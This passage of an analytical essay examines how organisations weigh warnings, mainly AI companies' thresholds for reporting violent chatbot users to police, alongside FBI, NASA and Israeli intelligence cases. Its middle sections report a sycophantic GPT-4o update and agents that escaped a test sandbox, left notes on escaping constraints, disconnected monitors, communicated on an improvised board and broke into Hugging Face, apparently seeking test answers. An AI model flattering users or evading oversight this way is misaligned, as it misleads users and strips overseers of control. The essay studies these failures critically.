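Direct evidence of this motive is hard to find, because few people admit to it and most may be unaware of it. Zeira's remark about the country's nerves shows that he weighed the effect on the public, but not that he was protecting himself. One reported decision from 2023 does not fit the theory well. On the night before the attack, Hamas operatives activated Israeli SIM cards, and the head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, turned down a request for a meeting to assess the situation. Israel National News attributed this to a journalist's account of the Turgeman panel's findings. A meeting would have had few consequences for him, so a belief that Hamas would not attack explains his refusal better than a fear of the consequences of acting.

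At AI companies, acting on a warning may create problems for the people responsible for growth or public image. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the company's investigators, which OpenAI denies.

### A flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic (too ready to please). The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

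Before OpenAI launched the update, experienced staff tested the new model by talking to it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. The automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between these results and what it called "only" the subjective flags of its testers. It launched the update, which it later wrote was "the wrong call." The release finished on a Friday, the problem was obvious by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

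OpenAI's account best fits the explanation that decision-makers held a fixed belief, namely that good test results meant a good model. The testers' rank doesn't explain much, since OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers. But a tester's feeling that something was off had lower status as evidence than the company's safety tests and, unlike them, could not block a launch. OpenAI does not mention fatigue or the cost of a delay. It would help to know how many of the five major updates to the model in the previous year also felt slightly off to someone. If all five did, ignoring the sixth complaint was more reasonable than it seems.

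The main weakness was in the user trial. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Because users tend to like flattery, a trial that measured whether they liked the model would have gone well whether or not the testers were right. A good result was therefore little reason for reassurance.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the evidence is only a tester's impression.

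### The red flags before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for answers to the test.

On 3 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that "multiple red flags" had come before the intrusion (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced. The attorneys general told the company to keep its records, halt such tests and protect any employee who reported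 wrongdoing.

These red flags came from Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, but its reporters could not establish whether the notes and the disconnected monitors had anything to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The letter left out this caveat. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, OpenAI replied that it took the questions seriously and was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by a committee of its board.

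The review, published on 26 August, contained better evidence of missed warnings than the letter did. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

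The June decision is the only one in which people clearly looked at a warning and discounted it, and they were on-call staff who may not have been senior. In July, after the agents had caused an outage, other staff cleaned up the affected system and restarted the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Because this information had not reached them, they could not have discounted it, and this part of the case resembles the FBI's in 2001 more than Zeira's.

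OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have held a fixed belief that the activity was part of the test, since suspicious activity is expected in a test of hacking skill, much as troop movements are expected in an exercise. They may also have been reluctant to delay work by stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, were moving too fast to do things well, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). California went further when it sued OpenAI in November, blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and alleging that the company ignored obvious signs of escape. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials had admitted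 to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If staff knew about many of those incidents at the time and most had ended harmlessly, one more would not have seemed urgent. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI put speed before safety on 27 June. To show that, we would need to know what the on-call staff thought the alert meant and what would have happened to them if they had stopped the test over a false alarm.

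### Telling sound scepticism from bias

Senior people have good reasons to doubt warnings. Most alarms are false, and a manager may know things the reviewer does not, such as that the police are already in touch with Colin or that his former supervisor has moved abroad.

The outcome of a single case can't show whether the doubt was sound. Zeira was right in the spring of 1973 and wrong in October, though he reasoned in much the same way both times. Looking at how the sceptic handled the evidence is more useful.

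Sound scepticism relies on facts that would look different if the warning were true. On 4 October 1973 at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers did not know that war was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli who overheard them talking about an exercise would have learned almost nothing about Sadat's intentions, because the officers believed what they were saying. OpenAI's user trial had the same defect, and so does Colin's short-story explanation, since a man planning a murder might say the same thing. If the police had visited Colin and found no gun, that would be a good reason to doubt the warning.

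A sceptic who is open to being wrong will usually agree to a small check. Ben-Porat accepted that the Egyptians were probably conducting an exercise, and he asked for at most 150 reservists. Zeira refused, which is more damning than his forecast. The listening devices are a harder case, because if the Egyptians had discovered them in use, Israel would have lost them for good. In Colin's case, the equivalent request might be for an hour of an investigator's time, and a manager who refuses it should have a better reason than "he's probably venting".

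It also helps to ask the sceptic, before more evidence arrives, what would change their mind. Zeira could have listed what a military exercise would not include. No reviewer is going to persuade a manager who can't think of anything Colin might plausibly type that would lead to a referral.

A company could test whether its managers are biased by rank. It could give two groups of managers the same case notes, one under a frontline reviewer's name and the other under the head of investigations' name, and compare how many in each group would call the police. If the groups differ, the name is affecting some managers' decisions. That isn't always wrong, because the head of investigations may have a better track record, but the company could check that too.

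Of the reasons a manager might have for dismissing a warning, secret knowledge is the hardest for a reviewer to assess. A reviewer who hears only "no" can't tell whether the manager knows something reassuring or has stopped listening. The manager can usually say which without revealing the details. Saying "The police already know about him" would take ten seconds and might stop the reviewer from giving up on the next case.

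## Referral thresholds and the closing of cases

A manager can believe a reviewer's warning and still reject it because the case doesn't meet the written standard. OpenAI says this is what happened with Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. If that is right, the company could have rejected the warning without anyone being careless, biased or worried about their career.

### OpenAI's old and new criteria

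According to O'Leary, staff did not identify "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months later. If "imminent" meant within days or weeks, a reviewer who said in June that no attack was imminent was probably right, but the standard still excluded Van Rootselaar's case from referral.

Imminence is a good guide to how fast to act. A threat to shoot someone tonight needs a phone call, while a slower build-up might need only a report that a detective reads next week. But OpenAI used imminence to decide whether to tell the police at all, which excludes anyone who is serious about violence but not yet ready to commit it.

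A referral threshold that requires evidence of planning also misses the many dangerous people who never type out a plan. OpenAI had relaxed this requirement by February 2026. O'Leary wrote that the criteria were now "more flexible" because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT.

But the newer criteria still refer to a "potential risk of imminent violence". A reviewer who thinks a user may well kill someone next year, but not this month, could lack grounds for a referral. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June account suggests that staff read "imminent" more loosely than before, though her letter doesn't define the word. The letter also doesn't date the change, and OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If OpenAI changed the criteria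 in the autumn of 2025, it had months to try the new ones on accounts it had recently banned.

Some invented figures show how much a referral standard can filter out by requiring specific details. Suppose reviewers read 10,010 flagged accounts, 10 of which belong to future attackers. Among the attackers, 60 per cent mention a target, 60 per cent a weapon and 30 per cent a time. Among the harmless users, the figures are 10, 10 and 5 per cent. If these details occur independently of one another, a standard that requires all three would catch 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent, of the attackers, which is about one of the 10. It would also refer about five harmless users to the police.

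If any two of the three details are enough for a referral, the team catches about five attackers and sends the police to about 190 harmless users. Moving to this standard adds about four attackers and 185 harmless users, so roughly 2 per cent of the extra referrals involve real attackers. That is enough even for Luis, who wants at least a 1 per cent chance before he calls the police.

In practice, the details are not independent. A thriller writer may give the victim, the rifle and the time of the attack in one message, so a strict standard could miss most attackers and still flag many novelists.

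### What attackers disclose beforehand

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence. One of its oldest findings is that the people who make threats are often not the ones who pose a danger. *Assassination in the United States* (Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, 1999) examined 83 people who had attacked a prominent person or come close to it. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police.

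The *Safe School Initiative* (2002), a study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 41 school attackers. In 81 per cent of the incidents, at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack, but only 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. Some friends knew the date, while others knew only that something "big" or "bad" was coming.

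Researchers call it leakage when an attacker tells a third party about an intention to hurt someone. In an FBI study of 63 active shooters, James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun (2018) found leakage in 56 per cent of cases (88 per cent among those aged 17 or under and 51 per cent among adults). Jillian Peterson and colleagues (2021) found it in just under half of 170 mass public shooters.

Even a perfect standard for judging what people say would miss the many attackers who say nothing. For those who do say something, the evidence favours OpenAI's newer criteria, because an attacker is much more likely to let a hint slip than to announce a target, a weapon and a time.

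But these studies all start with people who attacked, so they can't show how many people talk about killing and never do it. Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2004) instead followed 188 threats by pupils in Virginia schools, where staff used a fixed procedure to assess each one. Staff settled about 70 per cent of them quickly as jokes or flashes of anger, and the researchers found no sign that any pupil had carried out a threat. With only 188 cases, this doesn't rule out a 1 per cent risk, the level at which Luis would make a referral.

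It is also unclear how well findings about friends and relatives apply to chatbots. People may tell a friend about a planned attack because they want someone to stop them, but they often go to a chatbot for help with it. According to ASIS International, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 used ChatGPT to ask about explosives and evading the police, and a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. Neither case was leakage in the usual sense, so an AI company's standard should probably give more weight to practical questions, such as Colin's about the night shift, than a school's would.

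OpenAI may also miss some threats to others because it handles suicide separately. In 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The rule is humane, but the FBI study found that 48 per cent of the shooters had been suicidal at some point before the attack. A reviewer who files a conversation under self-harm should still check whether the user also intends to harm others.

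### The call about Nikolas Cruz

On 5 January 2018 a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz phoned the FBI's national tip line. She said he was "going to explode" and that she worried about him "getting into a school and just shooting the place up", according to a transcript that American newspapers later published. She described his guns, his cruelty to animals and his Instagram posts, and gave his account names. On 14 February he killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida.

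The intake worker who took the call searched the FBI's records and found an earlier tip. In September 2017 Ben Bennight, a bail bondsman in Mississippi, had reported a comment that a user named "nikolas cruz" left on one of his YouTube videos: "Im going to be a professional school shooter". Agents interviewed Bennight and searched databases but could not identify the commenter, and they closed the lead that October. The FBI later said the comment had included no time, location or information about the writer's true identity.

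After finding this, the intake worker talked to a supervisor, and the FBI closed the January tip too, without sending it to the Miami field office.

Two days after the Parkland shooting, the FBI admitted that its staff should have assessed the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to Miami, and that they had not followed these rules. The warning would have been passed on if they had, whereas OpenAI says its staff did apply their rule in June 2025 and the case fell short of it. But the Parkland caller named no school and no date, so an intake worker applying a test of "credible and imminent planning" could have closed her tip without breaking any rule.

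Nobody can be sure that the FBI's Miami office would have stopped Nikolas Cruz. In November 2017, a caller had told the local sheriff's office that Cruz could be "a school shooter in the making", but the office did not write a report. Cruz had bought his rifle legally, and until after the shooting, Florida had no law allowing a court to take guns from a dangerous owner. FBI agents could still have talked to Cruz, his school and the people he lived with.

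### Closing a case and reopening it

In September the FBI had a threat but did not know who had made it. The January caller named the man, described his guns and said she feared a school shooting. Together, the two tips were far more alarming than either alone, and matching them removed the reason for closing the first. The FBI's search found the match, but the bureau had no effective rule for what to do after finding one.

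Someone in a hurry may assume that a closed file means an agent investigated the subject and judged him harmless, even if agents never located him. A trust and safety team should therefore record why it closed a case, with enough detail for the next reviewer to know what would change the decision.

| Why the team closed the case | What should reopen it |
|---|---|
| Nobody could identify the user | A name, a linked account or a tip from outside |
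| The user seemed to be writing fiction | Questions about real places, people or routines |
| The user seemed to have no weapon | Any sign of buying, borrowing or making one |
| The case fell below the referral threshold | A second flag, or a change to the threshold |
| The police already knew about the user | Serious new messages the police haven't seen |

The last reason on that list needs care, because police who know about a person may not know what the person has typed since.

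The rule about a changed threshold would have mattered most at OpenAI. A company that loosens its referral criteria has in effect concluded that some of its past decisions not to refer were wrong, so it should review those cases, starting with the most recent and most serious. A year of accounts banned for violence could be a lot to read, but software could rank them before staff read them, and staff had already judged at least some of them worth discussing.

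A single reviewer has to be able to dismiss an obviously harmless flag, or the company would need twice the staff. Once a reviewer has recommended calling the police, closing the case should require a second person who has read the original messages. Two people dealt with the Parkland call, so a second opinion does not guarantee the right decision. A second opinion is much less useful if the second person only hears the first one describe the case.

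Reviewers can also err by clearing a dangerous account. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A human safety team reviewed the account the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She alleges that the company still failed to suspend his access or warn anyone named in his chats. If she is right, the software's flag was more accurate than the human decision that followed it.

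Companies already reopen cases when users appeal. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or around 3 per cent. Nobody appeals when a case is dismissed, so only the company can reopen it.

To be able to reopen cases, a company has to keep people's most disturbing messages. It could delete each file after a fixed period, perhaps two years, if nothing new has happened. Van Rootselaar's case would have been well within that period.

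### Anthropic's calls to the police

Three referrals by Anthropic have become public since August, all over very explicit messages.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user said he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which drew on the *San Francisco Standard*'s report. The man told the *Standard* he had been joking. Police had not arrested him by 4 September. Boguslaw reported in the *American Prospect* that Anthropic had refused to show officers the messages, citing its own policy.

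The second case was in Florida. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right then. The next night she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to Constantin (2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She said she used AI like a diary. She faces a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*).

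In the newest case, a South Korean man in his 40s, annoyed by one of Claude's answers on 24 November, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives as freight. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police on 2 December. Officers went to his flat with a special operations unit on standby, found no explosives and closed the case on the spot, according to Kim (2026), *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. The man said he had been angry and was swearing as a joke. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) also reported the case.

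The Florida woman named a target, a weapon and a time, so she would have met even a very strict standard. The two men said afterwards that they had been joking. They might have said that even if it weren't true, but all three users' messages do read more like outbursts than preparations. Colin's questions are calmer and, in some respects, more worrying.

Even threats this explicit took days to reach an officer who could act on them. In San Francisco, more than three days passed before Anthropic told the police. In the Korean case, Kim reported that the company passed the message to the FBI immediately, but it had to go through two countries' police. Officers reached the man's flat eight days after he wrote it, by which time he could have mailed a bomb if he had really had one.

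Two of the three threats were against Anthropic itself. A company has an interest in its own staff's safety, and Brinsa mentions that guards later stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. It would be troubling if threats against an AI executive were reported to the police more readily than threats against a warehouse supervisor. Three cases are too few to establish that, and journalists are more likely to hear about threats to a famous company.

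### The case for a high threshold

Lower thresholds expose many more people to strangers reading their private thoughts. People tell chatbots things they would be ashamed to tell a friend, including violent fantasies they have no intention of acting on. Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a duty to report would be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies also handle people's emails, texts and stored documents. A rule written with Van Rootselaar in mind could cover nearly everything anyone writes.

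Police visits can do serious harm, and a company can't make the police treat a case as uncertain, even if it describes it that way. Officers who expect an armed killer may frighten or shoot someone who is confused, ill or slow to open the door. US police kill about a thousand people a year, and the *Washington Post*'s database has recorded signs of mental illness in roughly a fifth of those they shot. Even a peaceful visit may lead to a prosecution. In May 2022, the same Florida sheriff's office arrested a 10-year-old over a text about a school shooting. The sheriff said the child had "made a fake threat" and was now "experiencing real consequences" (WINK News, 2022). That December, WINK News (2022) reported that the boy faced a felony charge for what he says was a joke to a friend.

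Too many reports could also make the serious ones harder to find. Companies must report child exploitation, and they send far more reports than the police can investigate. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford (2024) found that officers struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many lacked useful detail. Banks also report a great deal, because they risk a large fine if they miss money laundering but usually risk nothing if they report an innocent customer. The US Treasury received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. An AI company with a legal duty to report would have the same incentive. The FBI tip line that failed in January 2018 was already handling more than a million calls and messages a year.

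The last objection is that people who expect a referral will stop confiding. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might send conversations to the police, Futurism reported that users were angry, including one who complained that the company would rather call the police than fix its product. Their anger doesn't prove that dangerous users will stop confiding, but there is some evidence from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn of violent patients, and estimated that the laws raised homicides by about 5 per cent. One possible reason is that patients stopped talking about violence or therapists avoided asking about it. A comparison between states can't rule out every other cause, and a chatbot is not a therapist. But if ChatGPT persuades even a few violent people to seek help, scaring them away does harm that a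 count of referrals won't include.

These are strong reasons against referring everyone whose messages are disturbing, but weaker reasons for the old OpenAI test, which screened people partly by whether they had disclosed a plan. A company could keep referrals rare by choosing the most dangerous cases and no longer requiring a timetable.

### Who sets the threshold

Outsiders can't judge very well whether companies have chosen well, because the published rules are vague. Constantin noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its guidance on government requests has a narrower exception for emergencies that may involve "imminent physical harm or death". A threat to burn down an empty building next spring would fall under the first wording but not the second.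 The two documents deal with somewhat different situations, but a user trying to work out what Anthropic might report would have to guess which applies.

Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno's paper *AI Accomplices?* examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November. Brinsa, writing about the paper and the Anthropic cases, complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who does it, how fast or against what threshold. The policies also leave out what happens to the conversations the company decides not to report.

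Geist thinks the law should begin by requiring companies to disclose their standards for escalating cases beyond a ban and to publish yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If the standards turned out to be too strict, governments could set uniform ones. He also thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, which is a good protection against hindsight bias.

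Disclosure might have led someone to ask, before the attack, why a company would refer a case only when it saw imminent planning, though disclosure alone would not have sent anyone to Tumbler Ridge. Publishing a standard helps people evade it, but Geist's proposal doesn't require a company to reveal its software's cut-offs or the phrases the software looks for.

In February, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum threshold in addition to disclosure, saying companies "cannot be trusted to set their own", Global News reported. Giansante makes a similar case in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, noting that banks and health professionals already have duties to report. The comparison with health professionals is better for her purposes because they usually know the patient, whereas an AI company knows what a stranger typed.

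When Giansante wrote in late May, Canada did not legally require AI companies to alert the authorities. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots using the seven categories of harm in Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act. About a third of 420 sustained attempts to get harmful content succeeded in full. Rules about what a chatbot may write would not by themselves determine when its maker must call the police.

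In the United States, the most immediate attempt to create a duty is the Tumbler Ridge litigation. Two existing California AI laws address related risks, but neither would have required a report about Van Rootselaar. One requires makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. The other requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the authorities within 24 hours about certain safety incidents that put lives at imminent risk, such as losing control of a model.

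A legal duty to report would take some discretion away from companies that may prefer to stay quiet. But if Parliament copied "credible and imminent", it would turn the weakness of OpenAI's old test into law. A duty that punished only missed reports would encourage companies to report everything. A better law might require a prompt assessment by qualified people, set a threshold that doesn't depend on a stated time, and protect companies that reasonably decide not to report.

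### Between silence and the police

A second review by someone with relevant training, such as the behavioural experts OpenAI now consults, is the least intrusive step. In the invented example, the looser standard flagged 5 attackers and 190 harmless users. If experts referred four of the attackers and cleared 80 per cent of the harmless users, the police would receive 42 cases, about one in ten of which would involve an attacker. At two hours per case, the reviews would take about 390 hours, or ten working weeks for one person, so the experts would have to review urgent cases first.

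Some of those experts could work outside the company. Giansante wrote that after Tumbler Ridge, Canada's AI minister and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Outsiders would have less reason to protect OpenAI's image and would know more about local services. They would also add another group of people reading private messages, possibly on behalf of a government.

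A company can contact a parent or another trusted person, who may know things it doesn't. In the FBI study, the people who noticed worrying behaviour were often partners, relatives and, for students, schoolmates. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had leaked their plans were more likely to have been suicidal or to have had counselling, and suggested that leakage may be a cry for help. A father can ask his son what is wrong and lock up the guns, but he may also own the guns, make excuses or be in danger himself. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother first. Before contacting anyone, a reviewer should at least check whether that person is mentioned in the threats.

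The company could also keep watching. Boguslaw, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that Anthropic's security staff track "concerning behavior over time" through what they call a person-of-interest process. He sees this as surveillance of the company's critics, and a list of dangerous people could easily grow to include people who are only annoying. For a case like Colin's, the company could limit the monitoring to a single account, block any help with weapons and have a reviewer reread the conversation after a week and again after a month. If nothing more happened, the monitoring would stop. The risk is that Colin acts before the first review. He also wouldn't know that anyone was reading his messages unless the company had told its users about the practice.

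Banning a user makes that user harder to monitor. The user loses the chatbot's help but may go to another company, where nobody has seen the earlier messages. OpenAI might have learned more by leaving Van Rootselaar's first account open and watching it closely than it did by banning her, but it would have been knowingly serving a person it thought might be violent.

A company can also make a modest referral, such as a short report asking the police to check their own records before deciding whether to visit. In Tumbler Ridge, officers knew about the guns and, according to Mother Jones, other worrying behaviour. The company can't control what the police do next, but it can tell them how sure it is and include the messages, which Anthropic reportedly refused to do in San Francisco.

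## Who may refer, decline or close a case

A referral threshold has no effect until someone applies it. The recognised authority to refer, decline or close a case is called a decision right, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's public policies don't identify who holds it. If staff are unsure who holds it, a warning can lapse without anyone rejecting it, as happened at the FBI before a mass shooting in 2009. A holder who also has a schedule or reputation to protect may turn down a request before finding out how serious the danger is. In 2003, NASA managers with a launch schedule to keep stopped engineers from getting pictures of a damaged space shuttle.

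### Two FBI offices and Nidal Hasan

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. The FBI had first seen his messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical preacher, almost eleven months earlier. William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, later led an independent commission that examined how the bureau had handled the messages.

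The FBI's San Diego office, which was investigating Aulaqi, found a message in December 2008 in which Hasan asked whether a Muslim soldier who attacked fellow soldiers would count as a martyr. On 7 January, San Diego sent this message and another to the Washington office because Hasan seemed to work in the Washington area. It sent them as a "discretionary" lead, which under FBI rules let the recipient decide what to do, if anything.

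A supervisor in Washington took almost fifty days to read the lead, then gave it to an investigator on loan from the Defense Department. The investigator read it ninety days later, the day it was due, and finished in four hours. He found that Hasan had good personnel reports and a recent promotion. He concluded that Hasan was writing to Aulaqi for research and decided not to interview Hasan, and the supervisor agreed.

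The San Diego agent thought this work was "slim". He knew the Washington supervisor but didn't phone him, because he didn't want to be "the heavy". Instead he had a colleague email the investigator; both of them were on loan from the Defense Department. The investigator replied that the San Diego office had asked only for "action as deemed appropriate" and offered to look again if it wanted something specific. San Diego dropped the matter. According to The Washington Times (2011), an earlier inquiry found that neither side had taken the dispute to FBI headquarters.

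The case belonged to Washington by custom, but no written rule assigned it there. Washington treated Hasan as part of San Diego's investigation, while San Diego thought he was Washington's responsibility. Either office could have interviewed him or asked headquarters to settle the matter.

Meanwhile, Hasan had sent 14 more messages by mid-June, and Aulaqi had answered twice. San Diego's staff read all of these without connecting them to the lead. The Washington investigator didn't know that the database containing them existed, and he described Hasan's messages as unanswered. After the shooting, his supervisor said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen the rest. The commission found nothing in the FBI's files to show that Hasan was about to attack anyone, and it declined to guess whether better work would have stopped him.

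The FBI abolished discretionary leads in 2010. The commission thought this alone would not have changed the outcome, because the recipient of a lead that requires action can still choose the action. It asked for written rules on who owns a lead, how offices settle disagreements, and how soon someone must read and finish routine work. It also recommended that nobody on loan from another agency lead an inquiry into one of that agency's employees. The investigator's worry about harming Hasan's military career seems to have been a large part of why nobody interviewed him.

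### The pictures of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. During the launch, a large piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing. Engineers on the ground wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* traces three separate requests for pictures.

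Two managers asked the Defense Department for pictures without the permission of Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission. When she heard, she asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She didn't ask the engineers analysing the damage, although they wanted the pictures most. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

A manager at the main contractor had told the engineers that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked them what this meant, most shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. They also took the cancellation as a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to someone else's.

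Ham also had a stake in the answer, because she was due to help run the next launch about a month later, and NASA's rules would have delayed it if foam turned out to be a serious hazard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that her attention had shifted from Columbia's safety to the effect on later flights. This doesn't prove that she put the schedule ahead of the crew. A specialist whom the managers trusted had told them the damage was minor, and she believed that nobody could repair the wing anyway. Ham stopped the request on the seventh day of the flight. NASA later worked out that another shuttle might have rescued the crew if managers had been certain of the damage before that day.

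NASA's highest-ranking safety official also heard about the request and left it to the shuttle's managers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's safety offices got much of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check, a problem government auditors had pointed out in 1990. In 2002 a task force had suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any launch. The board didn't think this was a perfect solution, but it wanted an independent body with the power to halt preparations or step in during a flight.

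It also recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any exemptions from them, according to the part of its report published by Spaceflight Now. Its staff would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, makes a similar complaint about AI companies in an NPR article carried by OPB, saying that the only people looking at their safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

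### One yes or three

Decision rights affect how often an organisation is wrong, even when everyone in it is honest and equally skilled. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows this with a model in which fallible people evaluate good and bad projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, so one that the first person rejects may still go ahead.

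The same model works for warnings. Let t be the probability that a reviewer passes a true warning and f the probability that the reviewer passes a false one. Suppose there are n reviewers and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all of them must agree, the organisation passes

tⁿ of the true warnings and fⁿ of the false ones.

If any one of them is enough, a warning fails only when every reviewer rejects it. The organisation therefore passes

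1 − (1 − t)ⁿ of the true warnings and 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of the false ones.

The table shows the results of three reviewers' decisions on the invented set of 10,010 flagged accounts used earlier, 10 of which belong to future attackers. Each reviewer passes 80 per cent of true warnings and 5 per cent of false ones. The last column assumes that reviewers stop reading a case once its result is certain.

| Rule | True warnings passed | False warnings passed | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Total readings |
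|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 5% | 8.0 | 500 | 10,010 |
| All three must agree | 51% | 0.01% | 5.1 | 1 | about 10,500 |
| Any one is enough | 99% | 14% | 9.9 | 1,426 | about 28,500 |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 0.7% | 9.0 | 73 | about 21,000 |

A company that sends each warning up through three levels misses almost half of the attackers, because each level can reject the warning. Letting any reviewer refer a case catches nearly all of them, but police would have to deal with more than 1,400 harmless people. It also takes almost three times as much reading, because colleagues have to reread everything the first reviewer rejects.

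If the two managers had to choose between these extremes, Dana, who thinks a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, would let any one reviewer refer a case. Luis, who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad, would require all three to agree. But both would do better by their own values if two of the three had to agree. Compared with their first choices, this rule would cut the total harm from the equivalent of about 1,470 false alarms to 590 by Dana's values, and from about 490 to 180 by Luis's.

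In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees to their model and worked out how large they should be and how many members should have to agree, given the cost of each extra evaluation. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually not the best system available to the organisation using it.

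Whether a rule is strict depends on which decision needs agreement. The three-key proposal at NASA required everyone to agree to a launch, so any one person could stop it. An AI company could do the equivalent by requiring everyone to agree before it declines a referral, so that any one person could call the police. NASA's engineers had faced the opposite rule because they had to prove that Columbia was in danger. The accident board thought the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

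An AI company shouldn't copy the three keys exactly, because a needless referral does more than cause an expensive delay, as postponing a launch does. It sends police to a stranger's home. The company could instead apply the principle to small checks, by giving any reviewer the right to an hour of an investigator's time, the equivalent of a photograph of the wing.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

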